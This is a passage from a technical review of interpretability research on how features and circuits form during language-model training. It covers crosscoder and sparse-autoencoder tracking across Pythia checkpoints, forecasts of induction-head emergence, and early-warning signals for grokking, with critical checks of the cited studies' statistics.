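The design of crosscoders largely assumes that a feature's firing pattern never changes. If a feature gradually starts to fire on different tokens, the crosscoder represents it as several features, each present for part of the run. A crosscoder also needs the final checkpoint as an input, so it can describe a feature's history but can't be used to make a forecast at step 1,000.

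The sparsity penalty can also make a lasting feature look temporary. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains this effect in crosscoders that compare a model before and after chat training. If both versions represent the same concept, the crosscoder can use one shared feature or two separate ones, each present in only one version. An L1 penalty weighted by decoder length is the same for both solutions, because it adds up the lengths either way. A penalty that counts active features would be lower for the shared feature. The same problem can arise between two checkpoints of a single run.

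Warm-starting links separate dictionaries by training them in sequence. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on the first checkpoint, then initialized the SAE for each later checkpoint with the previous one's weights. Each later SAE needed at most a twentieth of the first one's training data. Each feature keeps its number throughout, but what it represents can change. Starting from the previous directions also favours small changes. Xu and colleagues repeated the process backward from the final checkpoint and saw similar overall patterns, which makes it less likely that the early dictionaries had used up the available features.

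Stecher and colleagues trained a separate SAE from scratch at each checkpoint and matched the features afterwards. This method does not force features to persist between checkpoints, but it carries a large risk that a feature will seem to disappear only because the next SAE did not learn it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the SAE's random seed. The SAEs shared only 30% of their features.

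### When features form

Ge and colleagues studied a middle layer in each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features were present in the random starting weights, and these weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at widely varying times.

Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Of the 32 checkpoints, 20 come before step 10,000, so a feature that appeared at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would be present in only 21, or 66%. A typical feature therefore lasted almost as long as it could have, at least when measured by a method that assumes a fixed firing pattern.

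Features also began to form around step 1,000 in two more Pythia-160M runs with different seeds, though Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart at that stage to compare the timing precisely. Someone could therefore have used the first run to forecast roughly when features would start to form in the others.

It is harder to say which features form later. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was 0.31, so complexity accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in timing. Timing differed more clearly between specific types of feature. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features that respond to the preceding token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features that fire throughout a particular kind of context mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

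A feature can also last without remaining important. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured how much each feature helped a model choose the right verb form, as in "the parents are" rather than "the parents is". They trained crosscoders on sets of three checkpoints and calculated the share of each feature's total effect at each checkpoint. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, a feature for the word fragment "-ans" had 53% of its effect at 1 billion tokens, 33% at 4 billion and 15% at 286 billion. A feature for prepositions had 99% of its effect at 286 billion tokens.

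Accuracy on the task had already passed 90% by 4 billion tokens. Many of the 100 most important features mattered at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but some clusters mattered almost exclusively at one or the other. Overall, detectors of particular word fragments gave way to detectors of grammatical categories. Similarly, in BLOOM, a multilingual model, features for single languages merged into features shared by several languages after accuracy had flattened.

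Some of this turnover may come from the crosscoder. Bayazit and colleagues used the kind of L1 penalty that can split a shared feature into two apparently temporary ones, and a feature with no decoder vector at a checkpoint automatically has no effect there. The shares also don't show how large an effect is, since a feature with a small total effect can still have 99% of it at one checkpoint. But Ge and colleagues used a different penalty and found something similar. When a phrase separated the subject from the verb, as in "the teachers near the desk are", three different features were the largest contributor at different points in training. Someone who correctly forecast that the model would go on solving the task could still have been wrong about which feature would contribute most.

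### Meanings settle before directions

Xu and colleagues found that features for single tokens, such as the word "century", were present from the start, while those for broader concepts formed gradually. They took the 25 inputs that activated a feature most strongly at the end of training and measured how similar the network's activations for those inputs were to one another at earlier checkpoints, compared with random inputs. For concept features, similarity started low, rose and levelled off. Choosing the 25 inputs requires the final checkpoint, so the measure can't be used to forecast features early in training.

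The features' directions kept moving after their meanings had stabilised. Xu and colleagues judged meaning by reading the examples that activated each feature most, so they could have missed small changes in the firing pattern. In one clearer change they report, a feature for the word "firm" first fired on both of its senses, as in "firm mattress" and "law firm", but by the end of training fired mainly on the second. Labelling it a "firm" detector early in training would have been only partly right.

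Ge and colleagues found that feature directions turned most around step 1,000. Directions before and after this turn were nearly perpendicular. They then turned more slowly, and the final directions remained noticeably similar to those just after the turn. This result can't show that firing patterns settle before directions, because the crosscoders used in the study hold firing patterns nearly fixed by design. Xu and colleagues' result is better evidence for that order, because the directions moved even though warm-starting makes them more likely to stay the same. The turning probe directions in BERT, described earlier, also support that order without relying on a dictionary.

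Stecher and colleagues tested how much the change in direction matters. In the final Pythia-160M network, they replaced the direction of each feature that had persisted with its direction from step 1,000 and changed nothing else. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats. The same change raised it by 0.61 nats in Pythia-410M. Removing the features completely raised the loss slightly less, by 0.90 and 0.52 nats respectively.

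An old direction is worse than none, as expected if the old and new directions are unrelated. Removing a feature leaves out its contribution. Replacing it with a perpendicular direction also adds a wrong contribution of the same size, which makes the error about 1.4 times as large. The experiment therefore shows that the step-1,000 directions were of no use in the final network. The network's whole coordinate system may have turned, as Ge and colleagues' results suggest, without each feature adjusting separately.

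Restoring the encoder weights from step 1,000, which determine when each feature fires, increased the loss by 0.58 and 0.44 nats. A monitoring tool built to detect a feature at step 1,000 would therefore probably work poorly on the final network, even if that network has a feature with nearly the same firing pattern.

Stecher and colleagues conclude that "function precedes direction", because the persistent features' firing patterns at step 1,000 already correlated strongly with their final ones. Part of this correlation follows from how they selected those features. They counted two features as the same when their firing patterns correlated, regardless of direction, so any feature that kept matching across checkpoints would tend to have a stable firing pattern. If they had matched features by direction, the persistent ones would have had stable directions instead.

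### The forecast at step 1,000

Stecher and colleagues examined four layers of each model at seven checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000). They counted a feature as active if it fired on at least 0.5% of a sample of 20,000 tokens. Between neighbouring checkpoints, they paired features one to one to maximise the total correlation between their activations, and accepted a pair only if its correlation was at least 0.5. A feature's lineage is a chain of accepted pairs.

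A feature was "persistent" if its lineage covered at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. There were 51 such features in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. Of these, 37 of the 51 and 29 of the 49 were already present at step 1,000, which Stecher and colleagues take as evidence that a lasting core forms early. But the definition excludes any feature whose lineage starts after step 40,000, because such a lineage can cover at most three checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues also note that under a stricter rule, which requires all six checkpoints, every persistent feature is present at step 1,000, but the rule guarantees this because step 1,000 is one of the six.

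The forecast is a logistic regression that combines six measurements at step 1,000 into a probability that a feature will persist. It reached an AUC of 0.80 in Pythia-160M and 0.83 in Pythia-410M. Most of its predictive power came from firing-pattern entropy, which is high for features that fire broadly. The regression predicts that these features are more likely to last. The next most important measurement was the containment index, which reflects how many other features have firing patterns that fall within this one's. The paper gives two different lists of the six measurements, so it is unclear which ones the regression used, but entropy and containment lead in both.

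Pythia-160M had 3,198 active features at step 1,000, of which 37 persisted. The precisions that Stecher and colleagues report for different cut-offs correspond to these numbers of features:

| Highest-ranked features selected | Persistent features among them | Precision | Expected from a random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 4 | 10.8% | 0.4 |
| 74 | 5 | 6.8% | 0.9 |
| 185 | 11 | 5.9% | 2.1 |
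| 370 | 17 | 4.6% | 4.3 |

The first row is the result given earlier, which is uncertain because 4 successes out of 37 is consistent with a true precision between about 3% and 25%. Examining 370 features (12% of the total) would find nearly half of the persistent ones.

Two figures reported by Stecher and colleagues conflict under the paper's stated definitions. The first is that 43% of the broadest quarter of features at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. A quarter of the 3,198 features is about 800, so about 340 of the broadest survived. Each of those lineages would cover all six checkpoints and so count as persistent, but the second figure is a total of only 37 persistent lineages. Persistence may also require being "root-level", meaning a containment index of at least 10, since one caption in the paper lists this among the criteria. If so, the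 persistent group was partly selected for breadth, and breadth would predict membership even if it had nothing to do with survival.

The other figure is an AUC of 0.76, which Stecher and colleagues report for layer 11, the last layer of Pythia-160M, after fitting the regression on the other three layers. But layer 11 had no persistent features, and an AUC cannot be calculated without positive cases. Either the test used different labels or the number is a mistake, so the evidence that the forecast works on unseen layers is weaker than it seems.

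Layer 11 is also where the forecast would have failed most clearly. At step 1,000 it had 187 features with a containment index of at least 10, about as many as the other layers. The number of active features then fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, while the model's loss continued to fall. An SAE trained on ten times as much data found 38 active features at the end of the model's training instead of 37, so Stecher and colleagues attribute the collapse to a change in the network.

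The SAE may still have caused some of the apparent feature loss. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that many SAE features never fire when the average activation is large compared with the variation between tokens. Subtracting the average before training prevents this, while more training corrects it only very slowly. In layer 11, the activation vectors grew longer and the same few features fired on every token, as would happen if the average were large. Retraining the SAE on activations with the average removed would show how many features the network had actually lost.

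### Removing the persistent features

Stecher and colleagues also tested whether the persistent features matter more than others. They removed whole groups of features from all four layers at once and measured how much the loss rose above that of a network running on complete SAE reconstructions. They compared the persistent features with "non-persistent roots", which have similarly high containment but lineages covering fewer than four checkpoints, and with "leaves", whose firing patterns contain no other feature's.

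| Group removed | Pythia-160M, rise in loss (95% interval) | Pythia-410M, rise in loss (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent features | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

Removing the persistent features hurt performance the most in both models. The difference is clear in Pythia-410M, but in Pythia-160M the intervals for the first two groups overlap considerably. Stecher and colleagues also say that the persistent features in Pythia-160M carry about 91 times the load of the leaves, but this ratio means little because the effect of removing the leaves was indistinguishable from zero.

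In Pythia-410M, removing the leaves hurt performance more than removing the non-persistent roots. This is harder to explain, because if a feature's importance came from containing many others and lasting a long time, the leaves should matter least, as they did in the smaller model. The persistent features mattered most in both models, but the ranking of the other two groups reversed.

Within the persistent group, almost all of the increase in loss came from removing features that are difficult to interpret. Stecher and colleagues had a language model label the group's 51 features in Pythia-160M and rate its confidence in each label. Removing the 19 features with low-confidence labels raised the loss by 0.91 nats. Many of these responded to encoding errors, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, or boundaries in web-page code. Removing the other 32, which included recognisable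 features for grammar and text structure, raised the loss by 0.001 nats. Both estimates are rough, with intervals of 0.06 to 2.55 for the first group and −0.31 to 0.17 for the second.

Stecher and colleagues argue that their result doesn't depend on the 19 low-level features, because the other 32 also meet the criteria for persistence. But those 32 have no measurable effect on the loss. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to find the important, understandable parts of a network early, because the persistent features the researchers could understand were the ones the network didn't need.

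The paper's broadest claim is that by the end of training the persistent features had "recruited" 64% of all active features in Pythia-160M and 53% in Pythia-410M. A feature counts as recruited if a series of links leads to it from a persistent feature. Each link joins a broad feature to a narrower one in a later layer that often fires on the same tokens. Broad features tend to have many links simply because they fire on so many tokens. The links show which features fire together, but not that the early ones caused the later ones to form.

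### Do broad features last, or are they easier to match?

Breadth could predict persistence because training preserves broad features, or because SAEs find them more reliably. In the second case, broad features would seem to last longer even if no feature ever disappeared. The matching rule doesn't favour broad features, since correlation corrects for the overlap two of them would have by chance, but the other steps in the method might.

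One of these steps is the threshold for counting a feature as active, which is firing on at least 0.5% of tokens. In Pythia-410M at the end of training, the median leaf fired on 0.9% of tokens and the median root on 4.8%. The leaf's firing rate would have to fall by only 44% for it to count as dead, while the root's would have to fall by 90%.

The short training of the SAEs could have a larger effect. Stecher and colleagues trained each one for 4,000 steps on batches of 64, or about 256,000 tokens, while Ge and colleagues used 800 million tokens for each crosscoder. With so few tokens, a feature that fires on 0.5% of them gives the SAE only about 1,300 training examples, compared with about 25,600 for a feature that fires on 10%.

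In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M that differed only in their seeds. They compared features that reappeared in every other SAE with features that reappeared in none. The features that reappeared in every other SAE made up 15% of the two groups combined after 50 million training tokens, and 76% after a billion. Stecher and colleagues used about 200 times less data than the smaller of these amounts. They repeated their analysis with more SAE training and with other seeds. The number of persistent features changed by at most 12% across seeds, but different features could have persisted with each seed.

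Unreliable matching could produce the reported survival gap without any real difference in survival. If an SAE found a broad feature again 84% of the time, the chance of finding it at all five checkpoints after step 1,000 would be about 43%. If it found a narrow feature again 36% of the time, the chance would be 0.6%. Stecher and colleagues report these same survival rates for the broadest and narrowest quarters of features. The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent, which is probably not exactly true, but failure rates of this size occur in practice. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 96 SAEs trained on one layer of a finished GPT-2 model, a feature from one SAE had a close match in another about 75% of the time on average.

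The features that reappeared in almost every SAE fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for those that almost never reappeared. So features that fire on more tokens are easier to find again, even when the language model hasn't changed. As a group, the unreliable features occupied nearly the same subspace each time, so they weren't simply noise, but each SAE divided that subspace into different directions. Likewise, when a feature seems to die between two checkpoints, the network may still have the same information, and the new SAE may have divided it differently.

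Gerasimov and colleagues also offer another explanation for the removal experiments. They removed groups of features from the SAE's reconstruction, taking four unreliable features for every reliable one because the unreliable ones fire so rarely. Removing the reliable features still did much more damage. This resembles the gap between persistent features and non-persistent roots, but it appeared in a single finished network, where a feature's history played no part. Persistent features are ones that several independently trained SAEs found, so removing them may do more damage for that reason, regardless of when they formed.

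Lim and colleagues, however, found that firing frequency alone only weakly predicted which features would reappear, with an AUC of 0.61. The closeness of a feature's direction to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary was a better predictor, with an AUC of 0.82, and six measurements together reached 0.87. Since frequency predicted reappearance so weakly, ease of matching might not fully explain an AUC of 0.80 for persistence. But Lim and colleagues' SAEs had far more training, and they matched features by direction, so frequency could matter more in Stecher and colleagues' setting.

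Broad features can even seem less durable when studied with a different method. In Ge and colleagues' crosscoders, the features that split into several successive ones were mostly those that fired often. For example, three features responded to long repeated passages, each during a different part of training. Larger dictionaries split this concept into more features, although after step 2,000 only one of them was present at almost any one time. With their threshold of 0.5, Stecher and colleagues might have counted such a series as one long-lived feature.

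*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) also provides evidence that early differences between features can be real. It rewinds sparse toy networks to an earlier state and retrains them. The sites that ended up encoding a feature started closer to their final code than the other sites did. Because these are toy networks, the result shows only that early signs of later features are possible.

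For Pythia, the most useful control would be to train several SAEs with different seeds on each checkpoint and apply Stecher and colleagues' matching rule to SAEs from the same checkpoint. Every failure to match would then be an error of the method, and the error rate could be measured at different levels of breadth. If broad features still survived more often after correcting for these errors, breadth would be predicting something about the network rather than reflecting errors of the method. A check that needs less compute would be to add Lim and colleagues' measurements, which require only one SAE, to the regression at step 1,000 and see whether breadth still helps predict which features persist.

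## When a known circuit will form

A circuit researchers already understand is easier to forecast than an unfamiliar feature, because they know what to measure and which part has to form first. The best-studied example is the induction head, which lets a language model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. Researchers have forecast its formation from the training run's settings and, separately, from the appearance of an early part of the circuit.

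### How an induction head works

If a story mentions "Mira Voss" and later uses "Mira" again, a model with an induction head can predict "Voss" even if the name never occurred in its training data. In general, the model predicts B after the pattern A, B, …, A.

This takes two attention heads in different layers. (An attention component contains several heads, each of which can draw information from different earlier tokens.) *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in a two-layer transformer. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it. At "Voss", it copies in the identity of "Mira", so the vector for "Voss" also records the token before it. In the second layer, the induction head attends from the second "Mira" to the vector that records "Mira" as the preceding token,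 which is the one for "Voss", and copies "Voss" to the output.

Without the first step, the vector for "Voss" would contain no information about "Mira", and the second head would have nothing to match. The previous-token head is therefore a natural early sign that an induction head may form.

To detect induction heads, researchers usually give the model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row, so that it can't rely on memorised phrases. For each token in the second copy, they measure how much each head attends to the token that followed it in the first copy. The average is the head's prefix-matching score, which is 1 for a perfect induction head. Induction heads appear suddenly, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) linked their appearance to a bump in the loss curve.

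### A date from the training settings

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 50 to 350 million parameters on web text, each for 1 billion tokens. They varied the batch size $B$ (sequences per update) and the context size $C$ (tokens per sequence). They dated the induction heads by the point at which the best head's prefix-matching score began to rise. With six Pythia models added, they had 35 dates, to which they fitted

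$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

where $U$ is the number of updates before induction heads start to form. Doubling the batch size reduces this number by about 23%, and doubling the context size reduces it by about 35%. Each update then contains twice as many tokens, however, so the model needs more tokens in total, by about 55% and 30% respectively.

Model size made no significant difference. The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and when Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to four fifths of the models, it usually explained 80 to 90% of the variance in the rest.

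The formula doesn't include statistics of the training data. These statistics mainly affected whether induction heads formed and how strong they became. Aoyama and colleagues varied how often the first token of an earlier pair recurred (the frequency of A, B, …, A) and how often B then followed again (the reliability). When reliability was 0.1, induction heads never formed, however frequent the repetition. When frequency was 0.1, they formed at every reliability tested from 0.3 upward. In a separate test on natural text, more repetition made the heads stronger but did not significantly change when they formed. That test had few configurations and a correlation of −0.64, so a moderate effect on timing is still possible.

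The data probably also explain why short contexts can prevent induction heads from forming at all. On natural text, none formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. In a replication note published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Tom Lieberum reports that a model easily learned induction with a context of 4 tokens on an artificial dataset. Short stretches of natural text rarely repeat a pair of tokens, but an artificial dataset can be designed to repeat pairs often.

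### How accurate the formula is

The correlation of 0.986 is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because the number of tokens per update ranged from about 500 to 2 million. Over such a wide range, a formula's predictions can be wrong by a factor of two for individual models and still correlate almost perfectly with the observed values.

Pythia has a batch size of 1,024 and a context size of 2,048, so the formula predicts that induction heads start to form at about step 390. When Howe measured five Pythia runs, the best prefix-matching score was 0.019 at step 512 and reached 0.93 by step 1,000. The heads therefore began to form at least 30% later than predicted, even though the formula was fitted partly to Pythia data. The checkpoint spacing also weakens the finding about model size, because all the models above 350 million parameters were Pythia models, and a difference in timing between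 step 512 and step 1,000 would be hard to see.

The error is much larger for OLMo, which Aoyama and colleagues excluded because its first checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, would probably come after induction heads had formed. For a model trained on about 4 million tokens per update, the formula predicts formation at 1.1 to 1.5 billion tokens, depending on how the tokens are divided into sequences. But Howe found that the first OLMo still copied poorly at 8 billion tokens and passed the threshold by 12 billion. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, used a stricter test on a later 1-billion-parameter OLMo and dated its induction circuit to 23 billion tokens, the third checkpoint examined. The formula predicts about 0.8 billion for that model.

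A likely reason is that the formula leaves out the learning rate. Aoyama and colleagues trained all their own models with the same learning-rate settings, so they couldn't see its effect. The formula may work well for comparing batch and context sizes within one training recipe, but these results suggest its constant, $e^{13.26}$, must be refitted for each new recipe.

A longer context can either delay induction heads or speed them up, depending on the task. In a simplified model, Muşat and colleagues proved that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, whereas in the formula it shrinks as the context gets longer. Their model had to answer only one question per sequence, so a longer sequence just added more wrong positions to attend to. In ordinary language modelling, the model learns from a prediction at every token, and a longer context also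 contains more repetition. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these benefits outweighed the harder search in their experiments.

### Forecasting individual runs

The formula predicts the same step for every seed of a configuration, but across Howe's 30 seeds of one configuration, copying appeared as early as step 5,650 and as late as step 7,400.

Howe trained two-layer transformers on an artificial language in which the current token determined the probabilities of the next one. Some sequences repeated earlier passages, and the distance between repeats varied so that a model could not succeed by always looking back the same number of tokens. The alarm triggered when a first-layer head's previous-token score reached 0.10. Howe counted the event as having occurred when the model's advantage on repeated random sequences reached 2 nats in two consecutive evaluations.

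The circuit alarm described earlier and a loss threshold ranked the runs equally well (both had a correlation of 0.977), but the alarm gave a median warning of 975 steps, compared with 50 for the loss threshold. The alarm came between 825 and 1,125 steps before the event in every run, whereas the loss threshold could respond as late as 25 steps after it.

A small early improvement in copying had a correlation of −0.03 with the date of the event, so a forecaster watching only the model's behaviour could have told that copying had begun to improve but not when it would take off.

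Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn induction. Ten were trained on the same language without any repetition, and five had only one layer. None of the 15 triggered the alarm. In the ten runs without repetition, the previous-token score peaked between 0.036 and 0.061, well below the threshold.

This surprised Howe, who had expected previous-token heads to form anyway and cause false alarms. But the next token in this language depended only on the current one, so looking at the previous token helped a model's predictions only when passages repeated. False alarms were therefore unlikely, because the lack of repetition that blocked induction also left previous-token heads with no use.

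### When the precursor forms for another reason

Howe next designed a language in which the probabilities of the next token also depended on the previous token, so a previous-token head was useful even without repetition. Howe again trained ten runs in which induction could not develop, and the alarm sounded in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400.

Natural language has the same property, since the previous word usually helps predict the next one. This makes the ten false alarms more relevant to real language models than the earlier clean result. A previous-token head is necessary for this kind of induction, but a model can also develop one for other purposes.

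Howe therefore required both a previous-token head and some early improvement in copying at the same evaluation. The early improvement was also unreliable alone, giving misleading signals in 2 of 10 runs. Together, the two signals caused no false alarms in either language. In ten runs of the second language that did learn induction, the combined alarm correctly predicted the order in which the runs would learn it, and it came a median of 1,900 steps in advance.

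The perfect ranking is slightly puzzling. The combined alarm goes off only when the later of its two signals arrives. If the previous-token head forms early in this language, as it did in the blocked runs, the improvement in copying must usually set the time of the alarm. Yet Howe found that the same kind of improvement did not predict timing in the first language. The relation between early copying and the event seems to depend on the language, so a new language would require new calibration runs.

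### The blind tests and a proportional rule

Howe tested the original alarm on two new configurations, with all its constants fixed in advance, and forecast that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The first configuration had a wider network and less repetition, and copying appeared within that interval in 10 of 10 runs. The second used a new artificial language of the original kind, and copying appeared within the interval in 9 of 10 runs. Each test also included three blocked runs, none of which caused a false alarm.

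Howe then found that the delay between the two heads depends on the learning rate and the batch size. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Either change would stretch a typical delay of 975 steps to about 2,200 or 2,300, so a forecast based on the fixed interval would have been wrong. The fixed interval had worked in the blind tests because the new configurations happened to learn at about the same speed as the old one.

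The proportion was much more stable. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the time from the start of training to the event. In half of the runs the figure was between 82.5% and 86.5%, and it never fell outside 73.9% to 89.8%. (For the second kind of language, this uses the combined alarm.) Since 1 divided by 0.843 is about 1.19, the rule is

$$t_{\text{event}}\approx 1.19\,t_{\text{alarm}},\qquad 1.11\,t_{\text{alarm}}\le t_{\text{event}}\le 1.36\,t_{\text{alarm}}.$$

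If the alarm sounds at step 5,000, the forecast is step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800.

Howe found this rule only after examining the 80 runs, so it needed testing on new ones. In five further runs with a new learning rate, the event fell inside the range every time, at 1.160 to 1.226 times the step of the alarm. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 55%. The range was also wide, because it covered even the most extreme of the earlier 80 runs.

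In the example, the proportional rule gives a range 1,250 steps wide, compared with 300 for the fixed interval. The fixed interval is much more precise for a configuration with finished runs to calibrate on. The proportional rule is more useful when a change to the learning rate or batch size has altered the speed of training by an unknown amount.

Howe has no confirmed explanation for the 84% proportion. One hypothesis is that parts of the network compete for the same weight updates, which would delay both heads when other things are easier to learn. Whether the proportion also holds for larger models or other circuits is unknown.

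### From small models to large ones

The previous-token head also comes first in real language models. At step 512, the Pythia runs had a previous-token score of 0.37 but almost no induction. Howe found the same order in the first OLMo and in OLMo-2. At 1 billion tokens, OLMo-2 had a previous-token score of 0.22 but could not copy repeated sequences. By the next checkpoint examined, at 21 billion tokens, it could. This supports the order of the two steps, but the checkpoints are too far apart to test the proportional rule.

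These results are far from a forecast for a commercial model. Howe's paper is a single-author preprint, and its forecasts for individual language-model runs all concern two-layer models trained on artificial languages. They also cover only one capability, whose circuit other researchers had already worked out. Most capabilities a developer would like to forecast have no known precursor, and finding one requires understanding the finished circuit first.

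Developers also train their largest models only once, so they have no finished runs from other seeds for calibration and no blocked runs. Howe suggests creating blocked runs by removing the training data that a capability needs. A developer could do this with small models, but would have to assume that the alarm behaves similarly in the large one.

### Forecasting grokking

Researchers have also tried to forecast grokking, the jump in accuracy on new examples that comes long after a network has memorised its training data. A forecast made soon after memorisation could make most of the training run unnecessary.

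In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for a sign of grokking in the first 400 training steps. They trained small transformers on modular arithmetic with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a setting that continually shrinks the weights). For each combination, they measured how strongly the training loss oscillated during those steps, and the accuracy on new examples after 10,000 steps. When they mapped both measurements across the combinations, the two maps looked similar.

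That comparison is the main evidence. Notsawo and colleagues don't report how often a forecast based on the oscillations would have been right, or its false-alarm rate. Both maps use learning rate and weight decay as their axes, and the experimenter knows these before training begins. The oscillations may only reflect which settings lead to grokking. A better test would check whether the oscillations distinguish runs that grok from runs that don't when all the runs have identical settings.

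*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) used a signal called the commutator defect, which measures how much the order of two weight updates matters. To compute it, one updates the network on batch A and then batch B, and separately, from the same starting weights, on B and then A. The defect is the distance between the two resulting sets of weights, divided by the product of the sizes of the two initial updates. It is zero when the order makes no difference and grows when the loss surface is strongly curved.

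Xu tested the signal on two tasks, translating simple commands into sequences of actions and tracking how deeply brackets were nested. The defect rose before the jump in accuracy in all 11 command runs that had both events, and in all 15 bracket runs that grokked. Changing the training to amplify the defect made grokking happen about 32% sooner on commands and 50% sooner on brackets. Suppressing the associated updates delayed or prevented grokking. This suggests the defect is connected to the cause of grokking.

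Knowing when the defect rises does not give a date for the jump, however. For the command task, Xu fitted the lead time as

$$\Delta t = 0.149\,t_{\text{grok}}^{1.18},$$

where $t_{\text{grok}}$ is the step at which the network groks. This is the quantity a forecaster wants to know, so the formula has to be solved in reverse, and the answer is ambiguous. An alarm at about step 1,550 fits grokking at step 5,000, with a lead of about 3,450 steps. It also fits grokking at about step 29,000. For runs that take longer than about 39,000 steps, the formula gives a lead longer than the run itself.

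Slow runs had low learning rates, so the learning rate would usually show which of the two dates is more plausible. But the forecast would then depend much more on the learning rate than on the alarm. Also, only two runs in Xu's learning-rate tests never grokked, which is far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

Xu also tested how concentrated the weight changes were along a single direction. This concentration fell before grokking on brackets and modular arithmetic but after grokking on commands, so it failed as a general precursor.

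Comparing signals by lead time alone can also mislead. *ILDR* (2026) proposes a signal based on how well a network's representations separate the classes. In one experiment, the network grokked at step 5,100. This signal gave its alarm at step 3,800, while one based on the size of the weights responded 400 steps too late. A third method, Grokfast, gave the earliest alarm, at step 3,100, but choosing between the methods would also require their false-alarm rates on runs that never grok.

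### The methods that failed

Howe's grokking experiments are the most useful here because they include that check, which many of the methods failed. They cover 466 runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits, some with changes that altered the time to grokking by up to a factor of about 100.

On new seeds of familiar configurations, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the delay between memorisation and grokking, with no false alarms on the blocked runs. It did poorly when Howe trained it on ordinary runs and tested it on runs with altered training. It had relied partly on the size of the weights, which normally indicates how close a network is to grokking, but the alterations broke that relationship. A simpler signal, which measured whether the relevant information was present in the representations, still gave 4,400 to 16,400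 steps of warning but was more prone to false alarms.

The same features that prevented false alarms had made the combined forecaster fragile. Howe partly fixed this by accepting an alarm from the simpler signal only when the size of the weights was in a range that earlier experiments had shown to permit grokking. On the altered runs, this method still gave a median warning of 12,400 steps and missed none of them. Thresholds fitted to one of the two tasks still did not work on the other.

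On modular arithmetic, no method kept its false-alarm rate below 5%. Some blocked runs developed much of the right structure but never grokked, and they showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before grokking.

The most impressive result also disappeared on retesting. A method that needed no labelled examples had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In new runs it raised false alarms, and Howe found that it had mostly been detecting which runs used altered training. This error is easy to miss when the alteration also changes when grokking occurs, because a signal that detects the alteration will then appear to predict the timing of grokking.

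### Circuits that fade or change role

A circuit may form when forecast but not last until the end of training. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, Howe found that the best prefix-matching score fell from 0.93 soon after induction heads formed to 0.36 at 67 billion tokens, about 22% of the way through the run. A forecast at step 1,000 that the score would stay the same would have been badly wrong. The score measures only the best head, so part of the fall could mean that several weaker heads had replaced it.

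In larger models, induction can persist while the heads responsible for it change. Xu examined ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a model that activates only part of its weights for each token. Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if its attention to the correct token was at least 50 times its baseline. Between 0.3% and 2% of the way through training, two thirds of the final circuit's heads already met this threshold. But of all the heads in either the early or the final circuit, only 29% to 33% were in both (a Jaccard index of 0.29 to 0.33).

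The two results are compatible because the early circuit also contained many heads that later dropped out. If both figures describe the same checkpoint, the early circuit had nearly twice as many heads as the final one and kept only a little over a third of its heads. A list of the induction heads at that point would have included most of the ones that mattered at the end, along with a larger number that later dropped out.

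Some of the lost heads became attention sinks, which attend to the first token regardless of the text, and removing these no longer harmed induction. Others became duplicate-token heads, which detect that the current token has appeared before. Removing those still harmed induction, because the model now used them for an earlier step of the same task. Xu's test had therefore counted some heads as lost that still contributed to induction in another way.

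Induction heads can also develop into parts of a different circuit. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tracks the development of function-vector heads, which carry a compact description of the task shown in a prompt. Many of these heads began with high induction scores, which fell as the heads took on their new role. The study found no function-vector heads that turned into induction heads. A head with a high induction score early in training may therefore become a function-vector head, but the score alone does not show which heads will change.

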